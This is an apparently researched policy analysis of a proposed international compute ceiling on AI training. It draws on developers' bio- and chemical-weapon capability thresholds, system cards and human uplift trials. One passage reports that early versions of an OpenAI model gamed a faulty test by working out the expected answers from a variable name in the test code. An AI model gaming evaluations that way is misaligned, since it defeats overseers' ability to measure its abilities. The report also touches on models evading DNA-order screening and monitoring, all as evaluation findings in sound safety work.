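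This supports Lewis's point about dual-use biology. He recalls that officials once considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons, and notes that checking from a distance is difficult without the other side's consent. But the unwilling party can be the United States as well as China or Russia. The United States ended the 2001 negotiations partly to protect commercial secrets, and American AI companies have secrets worth far more. The draft by Scher and colleagues would open developers' code and data to an international body, so the same objection would come up.

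### Counting chips

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that inspectors would look at computing hardware, not biology. Hardware is easier to track than fermenters, because thousands of firms and universities own fermenters, while a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest circuits on those chips. The largest training runs also need buildings that are visible in satellite images and known to power companies.

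This is a good answer to the technical half of Lewis's case, but it works better for a high ceiling than a low one, as MIRI acknowledged. By the figures given earlier, a thousand Nvidia H100s would take about 12 days to reach 10^24 operations, but more than three years to reach 10^26. They would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices and draw between one and two megawatts, far less than a large data centre. So inspectors could lose track of a few thousand chips and still enforce a high ceiling, but not a low one. Smugglers have already moved AI chips into China despite American export controls.

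Chips are also dual-use, since the same ones can train a model or serve its users, so counting them shows only how much training their owner could have done. To learn what the chips did, inspectors need records or monitoring equipment inside the data centre, which requires the owner's consent. The political half of Lewis's argument therefore still holds.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

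No government in this dispute was close to endorsing a ceiling. On 29 September Trump gathered technology executives at the White House, where six AI companies signed what *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By the end of November, pressure for something stricter was growing. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become, which would again restrict ability rather than training compute.

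The Trump administration has shown more interest in enforcing the ban on the weapons themselves. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw this as a chance to strengthen the treaty, which the United States had declined to do in 2001.

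China's position shifted slightly after Lewis wrote. In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. That counts against Lewis's claim that China was unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, but a hotline doesn't restrict AI development, and China remained free to continue at full speed.

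In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't impose one, and Lewis would expect a forum as large as the UN to produce little.

Several American commentators think talks could help create the shared sense of threat that Lewis finds missing. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests starting with a short list of narrow technical problems, including models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, and keeping any talks on regulation separate. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* likewise called on the two presidents to seek common ground on weapons without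 negotiating specific outcomes. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, lists individuals' growing ability to make such weapons among the dangers facing both countries. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, however, considers military AI the most tractable topic, because distrust over COVID-19 complicates any discussion of misuse.

### The disputed facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much benefit to give up for protection against a rare disaster. Evidence could settle, or at least narrow, much of the rest:

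- Do today's best models already give serious help with biological or chemical weapons?
- Do they help novices more than experts, and does advice remove the obstacles that have stopped past attackers?
- How quickly is the training compute needed for that help falling?
- Can people make a model trained below the ceiling dangerous afterwards, through fine-tuning, distillation or retrieval?
- How much help do open-weight models already give to anyone who downloads them?
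- Can safeguards and careful choice of training data prevent misuse, including after a model's weights become public?
- How many developers and training runs would a ceiling cover, and could inspectors find the ones that broke it?
- What would a ceiling cost in medicine, in defence against epidemics and in the wider economy?

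## Have frontier models crossed the weapons thresholds?

By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both treating their best models as able to help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. They did so because their tests could no longer rule this out, although neither company had shown that its models could do it. Both judged that their models fell short of a higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon.

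The difference between showing that a model has crossed a threshold and being unable to rule it out is important for a compute ceiling, because doubt may be enough to justify a filter on a chatbot but not a worldwide ban.

### What counts as crossing

Each company writes its own capability thresholds, but those the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025 share a core criterion, which is whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training make or use a biological or chemical weapon.

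OpenAI calls this level High. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help they would otherwise lack) that enables them to create known threats. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole engineering process on its own once connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's lower threshold in 2025 concerned people with a basic scientific education, who Anthropic assumed had funding and up to a year to spend. Google DeepMind asked whether a model could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

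None of these companies defines "significant" or "meaningful" numerically, and the Forum accepts that developers have to use their judgement. In the earlier example of a trial, 2 of 50 people succeed with the internet and 6 of 50 with a model. One company could correctly apply its policy and call this threefold gain significant, while another could correctly apply its own and decide that it isn't, because 88% of the people with the model still failed.

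By April 2026 Anthropic was using new names and somewhat different wording for its weapons thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers novel weapons, and Anthropic has since changed the definition of CB-2.

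### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic acted first, switching on stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It later described this as a precaution, taken because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop weapons. In its report on the protections, Anthropic wrote that the possibility of AI helping individuals in this way was "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

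In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors" of its o3 model to reach the High threshold, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (2025). He was worried about people copying threats that experts already know well, and said AI was not yet creating entirely new ones. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company treated it as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

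Google sets an early warning level below each of its thresholds to give itself time to prepare. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early warning level for these weapons, but did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold itself. In November, it judged that Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models of the time, had not reached the threshold. Google found that the model's information was accurate and occasionally usable, but generally too incomplete to help an attacker significantly.

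Within six months, three companies classified models of roughly similar ability differently. Differences between the models may explain some of this, but much of it comes from the burden of proof. Anthropic and OpenAI asked whether they could rule out that their models gave serious help with weapons, while Google asked whether it had found evidence that its model did.

Some outsiders thought that all three were too hesitant. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) used examples of models' answers to argue that the models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". Such examples can show that a model gives correct guidance, but not that a novice who follows it would end up with a working weapon.

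### Anthropic's findings in 2026

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The two are the same model, but Fable is the public version, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. In the summary, Anthropic judges "that the model has CB-1 capabilities", which seems to be a positive finding.

The detailed pages are more guarded. Anthropic writes in them that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as CB-1. It concludes from its automated tests that this model "may cross" the threshold. These pages are the better guide to the evidence, so even the firmest-sounding classification of the period means something close to "cannot be ruled out".

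Three automated tests are relevant to CB-1. On two long planning tasks in virology, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, slightly above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. The third test measures whether a model can get around DNA suppliers' checks. The model met every criterion for only one of ten targets, and Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a high score means the resulting designs would work.

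To reach CB-2, a model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons, so that a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. The model tested is already close to that standard on narrow technical tasks. It matched the best of 57 people, all from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, at predicting and designing genetic sequences with certain properties.

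Anthropic's case that the model has not crossed CB-2 rests mainly on red teaming, in which specialists tried to plan catastrophic attacks using a version without safeguards. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, tended to offer over-optimistic plans and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The biologists gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Some of this evidence also counts against the model having crossed CB-1, because novices are the least able to notice a bad mistake.

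### A threshold that moved

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). A model used to cross the threshold if it could "significantly help" capable attackers with such a weapon, but now it must be able to substitute for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic applied the new wording in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic review of all its models.

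In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and judged that it did not cross CB-2, while calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such a model would probably have crossed a threshold of "significantly help", unless its help did not extend to the most destructive weapons. The absence of CB-2 models is therefore limited reassurance, because it depends partly on a definition adopted a few weeks before Mythos 5 was released.

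In Anthropic's defence, "significantly help" is a loose phrase that any tireless research assistant might satisfy for a team that already has skilled biologists. The new wording describes a more definite event, the removal of the main obstacle to a novel weapon. Anthropic also restricted access to advanced biology on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 more tightly than on its weaker models, although its policy did not require this without a CB-2 finding.

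### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, relies on four sets of questions about laboratory work because OpenAI believes that practical laboratory skill is the main obstacle for novices. The pass mark for three sets is the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, and the pass mark for the fourth is based on the experts' most common answers. Astra often refuses dangerous questions, so OpenAI also calculates Astra's score with every refusal counted as correct.

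| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three passes out of four and concludes that the model should "precautionarily" be treated as High. One of the passes, on the multiple-choice test, depends on the adjustment. The test has 60 questions, and the two scores imply that Astra got 38 right, declined 16 and got 6 wrong. It was therefore right on 86% of the questions it answered, which would be enough to pass unless the declined questions were much harder than the rest.

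A bigger limitation is that no novices took part in any of these tests. The tests compare a model's knowledge with experts' knowledge, and OpenAI infers from the results that the model might help a novice. OpenAI says laboratory studies with people could still change its conclusion. It also thinks the multiple-choice test and the one on unpublished procedures may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between recent models.

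OpenAI tested for the Critical level with four tests of whether a model can predict the results of biological experiments, such as how changing a protein affects what it does. Astra failed all four. It came closest on a test where it scored 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600, almost exactly the same score as OpenAI's previous model. The pass marks are provisional. OpenAI chose the three newest after surveying 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to set.

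Astra's classification in cybersecurity went differently. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and in September it said that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". Companies are therefore willing to say that a model has crossed a threshold when they have the evidence. Testers can let a model attack a sealed computer system and see whether the attack works, but they can't let a volunteer build a biological weapon, so evidence about biological weapons will probably stay indirect. A government that waits for a developer to announce proof could wait until after an attack.

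The table below sets the classifications side by side.

| Date | Developer and model | Help for novices with known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | "could no longer confidently rule out" | Not reached |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High, without definitive evidence | Not reached |
| August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early warning level reached | No separate threshold |
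| November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Not reached | No separate threshold |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1 | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1 | Not reached |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | "has CB-1 capabilities" in the summary, "may cross" in the details | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
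| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "precautionarily treated as High" | Not reached |

### Chemical weapons

Both companies give biological and chemical weapons a single joint classification, but nearly all the evidence concerns biology. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological tests because the possible harm is greater, and that it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. All four tests behind Astra's High rating concern biology.

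Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to work with Mythos 5.1, and two found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Three people are too few to tell whether the third expert asked worse questions, knew more or graded more harshly. None of Anthropic's automated weapons tests covers chemistry.

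An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had even less scrutiny. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that model's system card, reports that two specialists in chemical defence tried the model and found it useful for speeding up work but incapable of novel insights.

For now, developers' findings give almost no support to a ceiling justified by chemical weapons alone.

### Why doubt supports a filter better than a ban

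A precaution is worth taking when its cost is lower than the expected harm it prevents. If *p* is the probability that a model can give serious help and *H* is the expected harm if it can, then a measure that prevents all of that harm at cost *C* is worth taking when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model capable of giving serious help with weapons would do $10 billion of expected harm a year without protections, that safeguards cost $100 million, and that a compute ceiling costs $5 billion. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is capable exceeds 1%, and the ceiling is worth having if that chance exceeds 50%. When a company says it can't rule out serious help, the chance is clearly above 1%, but we can't tell from that statement whether it is above 50%.

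A ceiling also has to prevent enough harm beyond what safeguards would prevent to justify its cost. If safeguards stopped 90% of the harm in this example, the remaining $1 billion in harm could not justify a ceiling that costs $5 billion, even if the model were certain to be capable. How much harm safeguards actually stop is a separate dispute.

Safeguards can also hinder research. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions, and later had to explain in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* how it would make them less restrictive for researchers. But a company can loosen a filter that proves too strict within weeks, while relaxing a treaty would require rival states to agree.

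Supporters of a ceiling can reply that $10 billion is far too low. If the expected harm were a hundred times as large, the ceiling in the example would be worthwhile at a probability of only 0.5%. The case for a ceiling therefore depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, and Anthropic's estimates span wide ranges. In the August Risk Report, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic estimates the risk from a novel biological weapon at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. It puts the chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt one at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10%, and the chance of the weapon's use within a decade at 5 to 20%.

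Multiplying these figures gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Mowshowitz finds the figures too low, particularly for accidental release, and asks how many such groups there are. If there were 20, the chance per decade would be between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 25, and the higher figure would justify some very expensive measures. Anthropic rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, according to a news item on the investment platform Webull.

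This weighing matters less to people who, like Miotti and Wasil, put the burden of proof on developers. A model fails their standard if its developer "cannot rule out" that it has crossed the threshold, and every model in the table except perhaps Gemini 3 Pro has failed.

Even then, negotiators could not use these findings to choose the level of a ceiling. They would need to know the smallest amount of training compute, in FLOP, at which serious help appears, and none of the companies' classifications was meant to measure that. Anthropic could not rule out serious help from Claude Opus 4, but such help might have first come from a smaller model that the tests underrated or from a much later model, or it may not have appeared yet.

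### Companies that grade themselves

Developers choose the tests, set the pass marks, recruit the experts and announce the results for models they want to sell. The usual complaint is that they will understate the danger. Others suspect them of exaggerating it, because warning that a model is dangerously capable also promotes its abilities.

A company that treats a model as CB-1 or High commits itself to filters that annoy paying customers. This gives it some reason to avoid the classification, so its doubts about the model are more believable when it adopts the classification anyway. The company avoids further obligations if it finds that a model falls short of CB-2 or Critical, so outsiders should check that finding more carefully.

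*Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, used Anthropic's published evidence to check the company's determination that the model does not cross CB-2. It concluded that Anthropic is probably right but found the supporting work thin. Anthropic had relied on the subjective opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. On the genetic sequence task, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times the resources given to the model, so the model's score may understate its ability. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities before release, although it had given outsiders access to assess other risks.

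OpenAI had SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, test versions of Astra before its release, including one trained not to refuse. Astra's 57.8% on the virology questions was the highest score SecureBio had seen, and close to OpenAI's own figure. Astra scored 61.6% on another broad set of questions, below its predecessor's 67.6%. It also gave the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading suppliers' checks, though SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the plan would work in practice. These results suggest that OpenAI isn't hiding a large jump in ability, but they don't settle whether High is the right label, because SecureBio also relied on a model answering questions and completing tasks at a computer.

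OpenAI's change of tests did not affect its judgement of Astra, which was also far below the pass marks on the retired tests. The timing could still look suspicious, because OpenAI retired two of its three tests for the Critical level and introduced three new ones just as it was judging Astra, its strongest model. One of the old tests was faulty because early versions of the model had worked out how many correct answers to look for from the name of a variable in the test's software.

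Government institutes have partly checked the companies' findings. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own confidential tests, and reported in December 2025 that the best models had overtaken biologists with doctorates on its questions. This agrees with the companies' findings about knowledge. However, the institute's published work on Astra examined whether the model could evade monitoring, not weapons, and the institute ran out of time to finish part of that work.

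Outside reviewers can find more when they have access to unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument was about automated research rather than weapons, but the companies' weapons findings rest on the same sort of judgement, and few outsiders have examined them as closely.

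Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the company's board, to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. But much of what the public knows still comes from companies' own admissions. For example, Anthropic itself revealed in the August report that its biological filters had been off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months.

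States that wanted to base a treaty on weapons risk would have to agree on what "significant" means, have people other than the developers choose the tests, and keep the definition and the tests fixed while a model is under review. The decisive evidence would still have to come from uplift trials.

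## Whom AI helps more, novices or experts, and which should set the ceiling

In desk-based trials, AI models have made novices several times more accurate on hard biology questions. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with models did about as well as novices with only the internet, though the models dated from mid-2025. People with doctorates write better plans with a model's help, but nobody seems to have published a trial of how much models help experts with laboratory work.

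Where to set a compute ceiling depends partly on whether AI helps novices or experts more. A ceiling meant to stop novices from making known weapons may need to be much lower than one meant to stop a model from replacing the few specialists who could design a new weapon.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone could use a fully equipped laboratory for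 four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and do the work without anyone's help. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so the trial came closer to measuring their full ability.

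Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. With so few successes, a gap of one person means very little. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The group with models mostly did better on smaller achievements. In that group, 69% grew cells to the required standard, against 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

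Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a single statistical analysis, which they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that a model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

If 10% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 14% would complete it with a model, with an interval from 7% to 26%. That range is consistent with models slightly hindering novices, making no difference, or more than doubling their success rate, but it makes a fivefold or larger gain very unlikely. Hong and colleagues put the probability of any gain at about 86%.

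A rise from 10% to 26% would still worry a government. METR, an AI evaluation group whose researcher Luca Righetti worked on the trial, gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find. The interval also applies only to the models that participants used, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Developers launched four new frontier models during the trial, and far stronger ones were available by late 2026.

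The trial was easier than a real plot because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. But it was harder in that they had only about 156 hours, whereas Anthropic based its 2025 threshold on an attacker with up to a year.

The results of a smaller trial leaned the other way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, who had never worked at a biology bench. They asked each one to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, which takes about three days. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, against one of the five with only the internet. A gap at least that large in favour of the o1 group would occur by chance about one time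 in four. After a second attempt, the count was four against three. The researchers also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of the institute's own tests, reaches more worrying conclusions. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using a model are almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. It also found that novices who can consult a model can complete difficult laboratory work.

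The second finding is compatible with Active Site's, since some people in both Active Site groups also succeeded at hard tasks. It is not yet known how many more people succeed because they have a model. The fivefold figure is for written plans, and large gains are common in written work.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, each worked either only with models or only without them.

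In this trial, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, or roughly 3.4-fold. The widely quoted figure of 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of success with models to the odds without them, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.053, and 4.16 times that is 0.219, or accuracy of about 18%.

One of the collections, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of practical questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists scored 22.2% without AI. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three collections for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, though, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

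The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using models scored 25%. The novices must sometimes have rejected good answers or asked poor questions. Since then, models working alone have widened their lead over the experts, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the virology test in early 2026 (*Section 2*).

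Models did not improve scores on one long virology task, where people averaged 58% without them and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the models' main advantage, finding the right information. If they are right, much of the help that novices get from models is help with searching. But this result is less reliable than the others, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

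Developers' trials with novices have mostly been small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers that had reported a controlled human trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a version of Claude without safeguards.

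Amazon has since run a far larger study with the firm Nemesys Insights, using an unreleased frontier model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes how 527 people with little scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used the model, and others planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which people had used the model.

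Amazon counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written with the model from the start and in revised plans. By that standard, the model helped only with radiological weapons. Biology showed the least gain of the four areas.

This is a demanding standard, since a model that greatly improved first drafts but not revisions would fail it. The grades also depend on specialists' guesses about what would have worked, because nobody carried out the plans. Still, the trial is good evidence that a model can give excellent answers without making a novice's whole plan much better. Specialists judged the model's instructions to be at expert level or above for 19% of the biological plans, but any increase in those plans' likelihood of success was too small to meet Amazon's standard. Unlike a question in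 the virology test, which has one right answer, a plan has many parts and fails if any of them is wrong.

The trial is also almost the only controlled evidence about chemical weapons. Nearly 140 people worked on chemical plans. The specialists judged the instructions to be at expert level or above for 69% of the plans, but found no gain in the plans' technical quality. The operational side of the revised plans, which includes avoiding detection, improved by almost enough to count as material. All the laboratory trials concern biology, so nobody has tested whether a model's help with chemistry is still useful when people work with real equipment.

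### Why help on screen may not reach the bench

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer and don't know what to ask next. Experts write most biology tests, in technical language that a beginner would not use. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost some faith in them, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

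The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's chat logs and notebooks. The DNA task began with choosing which pieces to join and how, which people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having ordered the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench.

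But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people started their last attempt with an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

The 41% success rate may be too optimistic, because people who chose their materials well may also have been more careful in the physical work. As a rough upper estimate, if all 60 people who ordered materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the worst mistakes, and they expect that new trials could find larger gains. Participants would still have to complete the other two core tasks.

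Better advice may not supply tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio co-authors (2026) object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but needs weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which university students and even some teenagers routinely learn.

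Other scholars see a greater barrier because some practical knowledge belongs to a team and is hard to write down. That barrier may be weakening, however. Revill and Jefferson (2023) describe how information technology has partly reduced the need for tacit knowledge in biological weapons work.

Active Site's results partly support each side. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, a task that many had assumed takes long practice beside an expert, but only 9 of the 153 participants completed the whole core sequence. Basic skills seem fairly easy to learn one at a time and much harder to combine. Jia and colleagues are right that inexperience does little to stop a patient person, but their conclusion holds only if the simplest route to a weapon is short, because a long one would still stop most novices.

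Machines may eventually take over some of the handwork. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and operate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with breakdowns. Turner points out that the demonstration does not show that a novice could do dangerous work there.

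Developers have tried to make their tests more like real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in November 2026, because tests built on charts and images from published papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. These tasks would close part of the gap, but they measure what a model can do without a person. So do the new GPT-6.2 evaluations that Turner (2026) highlights in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, one of which simulates a laboratory. A beginner using the model could still fail to ask for help at the right moment, or ignore the help it gives.

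### People with advanced training

OpenAI ran one of the few trials that gave more and less experienced people the same work. In early 2024 it asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions about creating biological threats, with or without GPT-4. The model raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the overall effect mild at most. RAND ran a trial in the same period with 15 teams, using models from 2023, and found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model.

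Later models have more clearly helped experts. To test Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete procedure for making a virus that is difficult to produce but already described in the literature. Those who used the model scored 0.64 on average, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. Procedures written with the model still had an average of 4.3 critical errors, down from 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody wrote a complete procedure.

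In a second trial, Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to plan a biological catastrophe. No participant produced a plan without critical flaws, and neither did the model working alone, but specialists consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model is "a powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities", which suggests it helps most when its user can already do much of the work.

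It is hard to tell from these results who gains more. Experts in Anthropic's first trial gained 1.7-fold, about half the 3.4-fold gain for novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. But the experts gained more in percentage points, 27 compared with about 12 for the novices. The two trials also used different models and tasks. OpenAI's trial used the same model and tasks for both groups and found that experts gained more, but its model is now very old.

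Hong and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the laboratory and found no clear sign that people with more biology experience gained more from a model when growing cells. But everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so the result is weak evidence about trained scientists.

A model that can help experts may still be far from able to replace them. A specialist's most valuable skill is often deciding what to try next, and *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested models on this with 20 decisions from the records of real drug and genomics research. Each model was given the information the scientists had at the time and had to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting about 41% of the grading criteria. Tests with one-sentence hints showed that the models often had the knowledge they needed but failed to apply it. A user who knows enough to give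 such hints could get much more out of the same model, which is another reason to expect trained people to benefit early.

### Which group should set the ceiling

The level of a ceiling depends on the kind of help it is meant to prevent. The table assumes, for simplicity, that models trained with more compute are more capable.

| Help that the ceiling should prevent | Evidence so far | Where the ceiling would go |
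|---|---|---|
| Serious help for novices with known weapons, if doubt is enough | Anthropic could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 | Below the frontier of May 2025 |
| The same help, if a laboratory trial must demonstrate it | No clear effect from the models of mid-2025, and no comparable trial of later ones | Probably above the frontier of mid-2025, but nobody knows how far |
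| Replacing rare experts on novel weapons | Anthropic and OpenAI judged that their models had not reached this level by September 2026 | At or above the frontier of September 2026 |
| Any significant help for trained people | Many models already give it, on a literal reading of Anthropic's old threshold | Well below the frontier |

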